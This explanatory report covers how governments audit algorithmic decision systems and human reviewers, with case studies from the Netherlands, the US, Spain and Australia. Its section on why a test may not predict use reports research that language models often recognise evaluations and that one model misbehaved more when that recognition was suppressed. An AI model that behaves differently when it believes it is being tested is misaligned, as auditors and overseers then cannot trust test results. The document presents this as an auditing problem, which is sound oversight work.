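**Every field should have a source and date.** The data showing Marsh's payroll gap should have included the employer's name, the date of its last report and a note that it had gone bankrupt. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a record that runs from the source data to the final action, with an entry for each handoff between AI agents. Agencies could record their handoffs the same way.

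Because SAVE searches other agencies' records, a wrongly flagged voter may not know whom to ask for a correction. Each source needs a named official with the power to correct its records. The agency that acts on the data should contact that official, instead of sending the person from office to office.

**Passing on corrections.** The source agency should keep a list of everyone who received a record, send them any correction and require confirmation. An auditor can test this by tracing 100 real corrections to each of four receiving agencies. If 340 of the 400 copies are right after a month, 85% have been updated. The auditor should then check whether the other 60 are all at one agency, perhaps because it loads new data only once a year. An agency that receives a correction must also review any decision that relied on the old entry.

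To test the whole chain, the auditor draws a random sample of people, including some whom no system flagged. She establishes the facts about them from payslips, certificates and interviews, since copies of the databases under test cannot serve as evidence. She then compares the facts with each agency's records and actions, and notes where the first error appeared.

The sample size an auditor needs depends on how common the fault is. Checking 50 Robodebt cases against payslips before the first letters went out would almost certainly have exposed the averaging problem. A false-match rate of 0.5% is much harder to measure, because a sample of 200 would probably contain one false match or none. The auditor would need about 4,800 cases to estimate that rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

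An auditor also needs authority over every agency in the chain. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8635, would require Homeland Security's inspector general to audit SAVE's accuracy, timeliness and compliance every year, according to Congress Docket. Homeland Security would have 90 days to submit a plan for correcting any serious failure. The inspector general could count SAVE's errors, but the Social Security Administration keeps some of the records behind them, and county officials decide whether to cancel a voter's registration.

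## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

An official checked Helen Marsh's claim before refusing it but missed what the summary had left out. The protection this kind of check offers depends on how well people spot a system's mistakes. How well they decide without a system also matters.

### How much officials differ without software

Officials who decide similar cases often reach different results. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions across the United States. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and 88% before another.

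GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical disability claimant's chance of winning at a hearing could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

If every claim has one right answer, a gap of this size means judges make many mistakes. Suppose one judge would allow 80% of a set of claims and another would allow 34%. If 60% of the claimants qualify, the generous judge gets at least 20% of the claims wrong and the strict one at least 26%. Whatever share of claimants qualifies, the two error rates must add up to at least 46%, an average of at least 23% per judge.

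Consistency is the strongest argument for automated scoring, because a fixed model gives two identical claims the same score, though that score can be wrong. Some of the variation between officials also returns if they are free to override the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a consensus among researchers that risk scores have changed bail decisions less than expected, largely because some judges follow them much more than others.

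### What research says about people who check algorithms

Automation bias can lead an official to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. People can also have the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice after seeing a system make mistakes.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad advice and reject good advice.

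London police officers who used live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations may not help, because in some experiments they made people trust wrong recommendations more. Green's article reviews existing studies, including several of his own. Some of the experiments tested members of the public instead of officials.

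Experiments in the Netherlands gave a less clear result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants a prediction and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. They ran the experiment with 605 people, then 904 others, then 1,345 civil servants. No group followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Participants did this whether the advice came from software or an expert, but the civil servants did not, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination. These results suggest that people don't trust software more than experts, but not that they check advice from either one well enough.

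### Child-welfare workers who saw faulty scores

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores most reports from 1 to 20 based on the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal scored 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

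The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had incorrectly returned zeros for some items in families' records. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers had information that the model lacked. They knew what the caller had said, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes in its summary of the study that they could look up the correct records. Marsh's official also had the full file, but he read only two pages of it.

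The study benefits from covering real decisions about families, but most scores were right or nearly right, so it offers less evidence about large errors. Workers may also follow many wrong scores even if they follow correct ones more often.

### A randomised trial in a bail court

The best test of whether a score improves human decisions took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone is arrested there, a court official decides whether to release them on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the estimates into a recommendation. From 2017 to 2019, researchers showed the official the recommendation in a random half of hearings.

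*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers could calculate the system's recommendation even when the official hadn't seen it.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Official required cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

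Officials agreed with the recommendation slightly more often when they saw it, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. They also did not reliably override the recommendation when it was wrong. Following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the officials.

The researchers could not see how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Randomising whether officials see the recommendation partly solves this problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and about 700 in each would behave well if released on a signature. If officials release 560 of those 700 on a signature when the recommendation is hidden and 540 when they see it, the recommendation has caused 20 more unnecessary bail decisions. The researchers can count the 560 and the 540, and they don't need to know the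 700 because randomisation makes it about the same in both halves. A benefits office could test its fraud score the same way.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found modest changes in decisions. Among people whose score for new crime was 5 out of 6, 45% were released on a signature when officials saw the assessment, compared with 58% when they did not. But overall, 28% of people in the group with the assessment had new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group.

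Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even perfect reviewers could not have improved the results much.

The effect of risk scores on decisions can also fade. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months. In *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

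There is much less evidence about officials who review text from language models. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to make the bail decisions. It would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the officials did. But no official saw Llama's answers, so the test could not show whether officials would have corrected its mistakes. The Home Office's asylum pilot could not show this either, because specialists had removed the bad summaries before caseworkers saw them. An agency that relies on officials to catch errors in AI drafts will have to test for itself whether they do.

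### Why some reviewers do better than others

Access to independent information probably explains much of the difference. The Allegheny workers could compare the score with the call and the family's records, whereas an official who sees only a score and the data behind it has little to check it against.

The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most studies of automation bias involve tasks whose answers people could in principle find out, such as diagnosing an illness. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in tasks that involve predicting the future, where even a good model is often wrong. Marsh's official could have checked the summary against the file, but he had no similar way to check the fraud score.

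Time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on a system. Training helps, but Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. An agency therefore can't assume that training will make up for a workload that leaves reviewers no time to read the file.

Whether officials disagree with the system also depends on the consequences for them personally. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility for algorithmic advice, reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly. It suggests that direct contact with those affected could have the same effect. But accountability can also discourage disagreement. If officials have to justify every override but never an agreement, agreeing is safer. An office could correct this by also asking for reasons in a random share of agreements. Some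 agencies forbid officials to override the result at all.

Reviewers may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount overly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. A benefits official who fears missing a fraud could have the opposite weakness and accept a false accusation more easily than a mistaken approval.

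### Can better review work, or does it excuse bad systems?

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should design systems that let officials depart from a score. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. If poor review is mainly a design problem, agencies can fix it by giving reviewers better information, enough time and the right incentives.

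Green agrees that some improvement is possible but doubts that it will be enough. An agency often buys a model because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Finding those mistakes can be harder for them than making the prediction.

Green also argues that human review protects agencies more than the public. An agency can praise a model's accuracy when it works and blame the operator when it fails. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system, and later the police chief, blamed the investigators. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system they knew to be unreliable.

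A similar problem arose in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it is supposed to change sentences, the court should ask whether it is good enough to do so. His argument is weaker for summaries, which can save an official time without changing decisions.

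Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it, with evidence that people can perform the oversight assigned to them. Developers would test the arrangement on members of the public and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers after launch. Green would have people decide without the algorithm unless there is good evidence that it improves their decisions.

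That default is hard to defend if the people are as inconsistent as the judges in Miami. Green points out that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform its process in other ways. But the agency should also test how well officials decide without the system, because a good system with poor review may still produce better decisions than officials alone.

His demand for evidence is reasonable, even if he is too pessimistic about design. Human review often frees an agency from stricter legal duties, so the agency should have to show that the review works. But tests cannot settle the whole dispute, because critics of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself and would still object if officers caught every false match.

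### How to test the reviewers

An office can measure a system's influence by asking officials to record a provisional decision before they see its output. Suppose an official does this for 1,000 claims, and in 150 of them the output differs from his decision. An independent check later finds that the system was right in 90 of these and the official in 60. If he switches to the system's answer in 70 of the 90 and 40 of the 60, seeing the output has corrected 70 decisions and made 40 wrong.

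This method requires officials to read the whole file first, so a summariser would save them no time. An office could use the method on a small random sample of claims and let officials work normally on the rest.

A minimum review time is easier to introduce but proves less, since an official can leave a file open and do something else. The minimum also has to fit the workload. An official with seven hours to decide 30 claims has 14 minutes for each, and with a minimum of 42 minutes could decide only ten. The office would have to hire more staff or accept a longer queue.

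The most direct test is to plant errors. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Marsh's office could copy closed claims, put a known error into each summary and mix the copies into officials' ordinary work. Officials should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The planted errors should be about as subtle as real ones. The office must stop any test decision before it reaches a real claimant.

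Suppose the office plants 40 errors that should change the result, and adds 200 files with correct summaries.

| Summary | Files | Reviewers changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| False statement added | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Decisive fact removed | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Correct | 200 | 4 (2%) |

The reviewers caught 12 of the 40 errors, or 30%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The reviewers missed almost all the omissions, the kind of error that harmed Marsh, so the breakdown by error type is more useful than the average.

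Suppose 500 of the office's 10,000 claims a year have a summary that would lead to the wrong result. If the real errors resemble the planted ones, reviewers will correct 150 and miss 350. They will also wrongly change 190 (2%) of the 9,500 results that were already right. The office would have 540 wrong results after review, compared with 500 if it had followed every summary.

For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad, review reduces the number of errors only if

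c > f × (1 − e) / e

where c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, f the share of correct results that they wrongly change, and e the system's error rate. Here the threshold is 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 38%. If the system were wrong in 20% of cases, reviewers would need to catch only 8% of its errors. The more accurate a system is, the more careful reviewers must be not to spoil its correct results.

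The 2% figure is also rough because it rests on only four files, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The office can't yet tell whether review does more good than harm, but it can be fairly confident that its reviewers miss more than half of the errors. It should repeat the test, since reviewers' habits may change, as they did in Texas.

### Why an override rate alone proves nothing

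Officials can override a system often and still make its results worse. Yet agencies often cite overrides as evidence that officials think for themselves, and Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. In the table, three offices each have 10,000 claims and 500 wrong outputs. Office A is Marsh's, office B overrides only wrong outputs, and office C overrides at random.

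| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 340 (3.4%) | 340 (3.4%) | 340 (3.4%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 150 | 340 | 17 |
| Correct outputs changed | 190 | 0 | 323 |
| Wrong results after review | 540 | 160 | 806 |

A low override rate doesn't prove automation bias. If a system made only 50 errors in 10,000 claims and reviewers overrode those 50 and no others, the override rate would be 0.5%.

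The Wisconsin trial shows why an auditor also needs a comparison without the system. Officials disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 24.5% when they had, so showing it reduced disagreement. Without that comparison, the 24.5% rate could be mistaken for evidence of strong independence. The 75.5% agreement rate also overstates how often officials deferred to the tool, because they would have reached the same decision without it in about 70% of cases.

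Override data is still worth collecting. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) recommended that the county clarify its override procedures and monitor how overrides affect decisions. Solozobov suggests watching for changes in override rates and decision times. A sudden fall in overrides could mean that the model has improved or that a new target has left officials less time for each decision, and the office can then investigate the cause.

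To judge the reviewers, an office has to check a random sample of agreements as well as overrides. In Marsh's office, the 9,660 agreements contain 350 uncorrected errors. Examining all 340 overrides would reveal none of them, while a random sample of 400 agreements would reveal about 14. The checkers should work from the original files without knowing what the system or the official decided, or they may repeat the same mistake.

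## What can an outside auditor test, and with what access?

An office can plant errors in its own files to test how well its reviewers work, but it also decides whether anyone else sees the results. An outside auditor has less to lose if the results are bad, but what she can find depends on what the agency, the supplier or the law lets her see. In Helen Marsh's office, she could have five kinds of access.

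| Access | What she gets | Faults she can find | Faults she will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Register entry, impact assessment, supplier's description | No named owner, no reported tests | Any error the office didn't write down |
| Queries | Summaries and scores for claims she invents | A payroll gap raises the score | How many real claimants have such a gap |
| Case data with outcomes | Past claims, scores, queues, decisions and random checks | Error rates, overall and by group | Why the model makes those errors |
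| Code and model | Rules, variables, weights and training data | A wrong rule or an unjustified variable | What officials do with the output |
| Live process and staff | Screens, logs, interviews and time beside officials | Unread files and impossible deadlines | Rare faults, and habits that change while she watches |

No single kind of access replaces the others. An auditor who has the whole scoring model still needs case data to learn how many people it harms. She also has to talk to officials, or study their logs, to learn how much of a file they read.

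### Registers, impact assessments and suppliers' reports

A public register helps an auditor choose which systems to examine if agencies fill it in. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems at 70 Dutch public bodies. Only 5%, about 22, were in the national algorithm register. Many of the rest were experiments. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems.

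Britain's register had a similar problem. In January 2025 it held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, although the government had announced almost a year earlier that publication would become compulsory. The number has since risen, but local councils and police forces still don't have to comply. Departments can also withhold details that might help fraudsters, and the Department for Work and Pensions doesn't publish how many requests for benefit advances its model flags.

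Canada's register is fuller but mostly describes tools, with fields for a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. Das and colleagues found that 24.4% of entries did not specify their data, and that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Some mentioned no limitations. One entry describes software that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't list the criteria. A department may have good training and error figures that the register doesn't collect, so an auditor should treat a gap as a reason to request the file. The register can also help the auditor find the right file. For example, the entry for a border tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods shows that the tool draws on 28 banks of personal data.

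Impact assessments contain more detail, but the agency writes the answers. Das and colleagues note in their study of visa triage that most of the questions in Canada's assessment are closed-ended. An assessment can therefore record that a bias test exists without giving its result.

Agencies often depend on the supplier for such information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 "FactSheets" that companies had completed for a coalition of American state and local governments. The form has 23 open questions about a product's design, data, performance and oversight. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive).

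Suppliers were best at describing what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. One company claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which an auditor cannot interpret without knowing the test questions. No supplier reported a result on a public dataset.

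The researchers also interviewed 19 people who write or use the forms. Suppliers worried about competitors and legal risk. Many also saw the form as a chance to advertise, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. Some would probably disclose more in private, so Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation. An auditor who reads "90% accuracy" on a form can usefully ask for the test files and the 10% of answers that were wrong.

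### Testing a system only through its answers

Querying the system requires the least cooperation, and the auditor can design the queries herself. In Marsh's office, she could submit 500 pairs of invented claims that differ only in a four-month payroll gap. If the gap pushes a claim over the threshold in 90 of the pairs, she has shown that it affects the system's results, even if the supplier says it doesn't.

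Faults that depend on a rare combination of facts are much harder to find this way. Suppose the model wrongly adds 30 points when a claimant has a payroll gap, a recent change of address and a bankrupt employer, and one claim in 1,000 has all three. If the auditor submits 1,000 random claims, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them triggers the fault. If the model is simple, someone who can read its rules might find the fault in an afternoon.

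*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the wider case for giving auditors more than query access. An auditor who can only query a system cannot test its parts separately, so she may mistake the effect of a filter around the model for a property of the model. Methods that explain an output from outside can also mislead her. With access to the model's weights, she can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal calculations, or retrain a copy to check for hidden harmful abilities. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to training data, development records and internal test results.

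Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest when the auditor wants to show that a fault is absent. Queries are often enough to prove that a fault exists, and 90 changed results are evidence whether or not anyone can see inside the model. Weights are less informative for a language model than for a short scorecard, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a set of rules. Companies fear that auditors will leak their models, but Casper and colleagues suggest secure arrangements, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

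### How journalists reconstructed Rotterdam's fraud model

The Rotterdam case shows what an outsider can do with access to the model itself. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, first developed with the consultancy Accenture, to rank welfare recipients for investigation. According to Compact, a Dutch magazine on IT and auditing, the city's own audit office warned in 2021 that inputs such as gender and residential area might influence the score. The city stopped using the model that year.

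Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent much longer gaining access to the system. Its reporters obtained the code and the model through freedom of information requests, and they also obtained the training data. They published their findings with WIRED and Dutch partners in 2023. The model used 315 variables and was trained on 12,707 past investigations.

The reporters ran the model on realistic profiles, changed one characteristic at a time and recorded the new score. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to score higher than otherwise similar people. With the code and data, the reporters also found a fault that queries might never have explained. For some variables, the city had reduced caseworkers' written comments to whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism could have the same effect on a person's score.

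The reconstruction showed how the model scored people, but not how investigators would have treated them without the scores. Rotterdam would have needed a comparison group to learn that. The reconstruction also came two years after the city had stopped using the model. An official auditor with a right to the same files could have done this work while the city was still using the model to choose whom to investigate.

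### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it built Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city later gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the model, along with data on its performance. They reported on the system in June 2025.

The city chose a type of model that lets analysts see how much each of its 15 variables adds to a score. It left out nationality, gender and age, but other variables can correlate with those it removed. Tests on past investigations showed that the first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens.

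The developers responded by reweighting the training data. To illustrate a common form of this method, suppose the data contain 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and past investigators found a problem with 400 of the Dutch applicants and 600 of the non-Dutch applicants.

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, problem found | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Dutch, no problem | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
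| Non-Dutch, problem found | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Dutch, no problem | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

After reweighting, nationality no longer predicts a problem in the training data, so the model is less likely to use other variables as proxies for it. In Amsterdam's tests, reweighting reduced the bias.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias returned in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also selected cases no better than the caseworkers did, and the city abandoned the project.

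The weights balance only the old sample. If new applicants have different incomes, addresses or benefit histories, the same 15 variables can separate the groups differently. Chance may also have contributed, because a pilot of this size leaves few people in each group. If a model wrongly flagged 30 of 100 honest women and 20 of 100 honest men, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The city could decide without knowing the cause, because it had required the model to be fair and useful on real applications and the pilot gave no good evidence of either.

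The Smart Check welfare scoring pilot shows that an auditor who had seen only the reweighted test results would probably have approved the model. Critics of welfare scoring regard the pilot as proof that fair scoring cannot be achieved, but a single pilot is too little evidence for that conclusion.

### The Dutch Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, looked less at models than at the organisations that run them. It first surveyed the government's algorithms in 2020. Ministries supplied all the information it asked for and made time for interviews, according to its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The audit office then wrote a framework for judging algorithms, because the government had no set of basic requirements for them.

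The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) tested systems in daily use against a framework that covers governance, the data and model, privacy, IT management and ethics. For each risk in the framework, auditors score how well the agency controls it.

| Task | User | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess medical fitness to drive | Driver testing office | Passed |
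| Match traffic fines to number plates | Fines collection agency | Passed |
| Send councils warnings about welfare payments | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Passed |
| Check passport photographs | Identity data office | Failed: could not verify the algorithm's judgements itself |
| Search for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Migration directorate | Failed: no agreement with the contractor on who was responsible for what |
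| Forecast where and when incidents may happen | Police | Failed: no check for bias |
| Score applications for Covid business support | Enterprise agency | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Assess housing benefit | Tax authority's benefits department | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Assess state pensions | Social Insurance Bank | Failed: weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor could not have discovered this by querying the algorithm. With the office's permission, however, an outsider could have tested the passport photograph system using pictures of people with different skin colours.

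An algorithm's complexity did not reliably predict whether it passed. According to the Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, and four of those seven failed. The Covid support model checked applications against data such as tax returns. It approved low-risk applications without an official's involvement, and the money arrived within five days. It sent the rest for manual review, including every application from a business that had previously misused the scheme.

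The Court chose systems with a large effect on people and a high risk of misuse, so it warned readers not to generalise from these nine to the whole government. A pass means that the agency controls the listed risks. It doesn't measure how often the system is wrong, so an agency could pass and still wrongly refuse some people.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying". The Court could not force them to change. It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

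The Court has kept using the framework. In 2026, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* tested iTrechter, a police system that compares data from number-plate cameras with profiles of criminal behaviour. Officers decide which matches to follow up. The police at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks that the Court checked. A prosecutor approves each profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year.

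But the police had not done the privacy assessment that the law requires, and for five years they had failed to replace the ageing software. For the highway team that the Court studied, they also didn't track what happened after a match, so nobody could work out how many matches officers followed up or how many led to a result. A system can therefore score well on risk control without any evidence that it works.

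### Who should do the auditing?

The people who carried out these examinations had very different powers. The table describes the usual position, which varies by country.

| Auditor | Legal power | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Can demand records, but only recommends changes | Strong on controls, often short of data scientists | High, with its own legal status |
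| Inspectorate or regulator | Can demand records, and some can fine or order a stop | Knows the service or the law well | Varies, and some sit inside a ministry |
| Ombudsman | Can obtain the files behind a complaint, then recommends | Strong on fair procedure | High |
| Hired firm | Only what the contract allows | Can be highly technical | Weak if the agency sets the scope and pays |
| Journalists | Freedom of information requests and sources | Varies, sometimes excellent | High, though they choose newsworthy cases |
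| Academics | Whatever access an agency grants | Strong on statistics | High, unless access depends on goodwill |

National audit offices have the best combination of power and independence, but they cannot examine everything. In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to estimate the risk of reoffending. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the service uses the tool in about 44,000 cases a year. The tool was not among the nine algorithms the Court audited. An inspectorate that regularly visits a service has a better chance of noticing such a problem.

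Journalists can't compel answers, but their reporting can prompt people who have that power to ask questions. In January 2025, the Dutch news site Follow the Money called a score for young suspects unreliable. Members of parliament then asked what the scoring tool was for and how it related to other risk assessments, and the responsible junior minister had to reply in writing within weeks (Struycken, 2025).

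Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) distinguish audits done with developers' cooperation from adversarial audits, in which a third party independently tests a system's effects (*Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*). A cooperative auditor sees more but may grow reluctant to embarrass the people who help. The strongest arrangement for Marsh's office would combine a public auditor who has a right to the records with outside statisticians who answer to that auditor. A hired firm could do part of the work if the auditor, not the office, chose the sample and published the result.

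### The American framework

Audit offices wrote most of their standards before AI was common. GAO designed its 2021 framework partly to let people who are not data scientists ask the right questions, according to the INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*. The framework also lists types of evidence to collect. Its four principles apply to Marsh's office like this:

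- **Governance** covers the organisation and the system. The auditor asks for the office's goals, the name of the threshold's owner and the technical specification.
- **Data** covers what developers used to build the model and what it receives in operation. She checks whether old fraud cases represent today's claimants, and whether payroll records arrive complete.
- **Performance** covers each component and then the whole. She tests the summariser and the score separately, follows claims through to the decision, and examines how people supervise the system.
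- **Monitoring** covers changes over time. She looks for drift, which is a decline in performance as conditions change, and for plans to use the score on another benefit.

The Dutch framework gives more attention to privacy and access rights. Brand and colleagues praise its detail but would examine bias separately from other questions about data and models. Neither framework sets an acceptable error rate, so an auditor still needs a standard from the law or the agency.

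### Spain's BOSCO ruling and the case for secrecy

Agencies often refuse access, citing security or trade secrecy. Spain's Supreme Court considered both kinds of argument in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a transparency foundation, had concluded from documents about the program that it was rejecting some eligible people, and asked for the source code. The government refused, and lower courts agreed that disclosure could infringe intellectual property and endanger public security.

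The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access. It held that citizens need to be able to check programs that decide on their social rights, and that the state's copyright in its software does not automatically outweigh this need. It reasoned that publication can reveal weaknesses to attackers but outside scrutiny also helps to find and repair them, so a government that objects on security grounds must show a real risk.

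The state has no reason to hide the fixed legal rules that BOSCO applies. Disclosing the weights of a fraud score is harder to justify, since a cheat could use them to avoid detection. A supplier also has a stronger commercial interest in secrecy than a ministry does. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company claiming a trade secret must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person who was scored may see.

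The same approach would work for audits, with the auditor bound to confidentiality.

### Why a test may not predict use

An audit covers only the version the auditor saw, and systems other than language models also change. The Dutch police, for example, frequently adjust their iTrechter profiles. Marsh's office could rerun a fixed set of 300 closed claims after every change and compare the results. The auditor should hold the set, because a supplier who knows the files can tune the system to them.

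Advanced language models are also harder to audit because some can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. They scored how well each model told the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

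A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the output. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This required access to the model's internal calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

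This evidence comes mainly from safety tests in which a model could deceive or cause harm, and a model summarising a medical file has much less opportunity to do either. But an auditor can easily check whether test results match real use. Suppose a summariser leaves out a decisive fact in 2 of 200 invented files and in 16 of 200 real summaries drawn at random from the office's logs. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The model may have recognised the invented files, or they may simply have been shorter and tidier than Marsh's 180 pages. Either way, the auditor should report the 8% from real use and rebuild the test from closed claims, with their scanning errors and irrelevant pages left in.

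## Who answers for an output that no official produced?

The official who refused Helen Marsh's claim could have changed his decision if she had shown him the physiotherapist's note. Older Australians who apply for help at home may not deal with anyone who has that power. An assessor interviews them, but software sets their funding level, which the assessor has had no authority to correct since November 2025.

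### How an interview becomes a level of care

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay out of residential care. Its eight funding levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. If the software places someone one level too low, that person loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

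Joan Petrie, an invented applicant, is 81 and has a neurological disease that is getting worse. Files that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe most of the steps her application would go through:

1. An assessor interviews her and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The assessor can add results from 11 clinically validated tests, which cover matters such as memory and mobility.
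2. An algorithm works out what she can do for herself.
3. It then considers how well her needs are already being met, for instance by her family.
4. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and support.
5. The result is a funding level, a place in a separate home support programme, or a finding that she is not eligible for ongoing help.
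6. A second algorithm gives her a priority category, which affects how long she waits for the money.
7. An assessment delegate, the official with the legal power to decide, approves her services and her level.

The Aged Care Rules, which are law, set out how the algorithm handles abilities and unmet needs. But they do not contain the regression equations, the statistical formulas that give each compounding factor a weight. Petrie therefore could not work out her own level even if she read all the published law.

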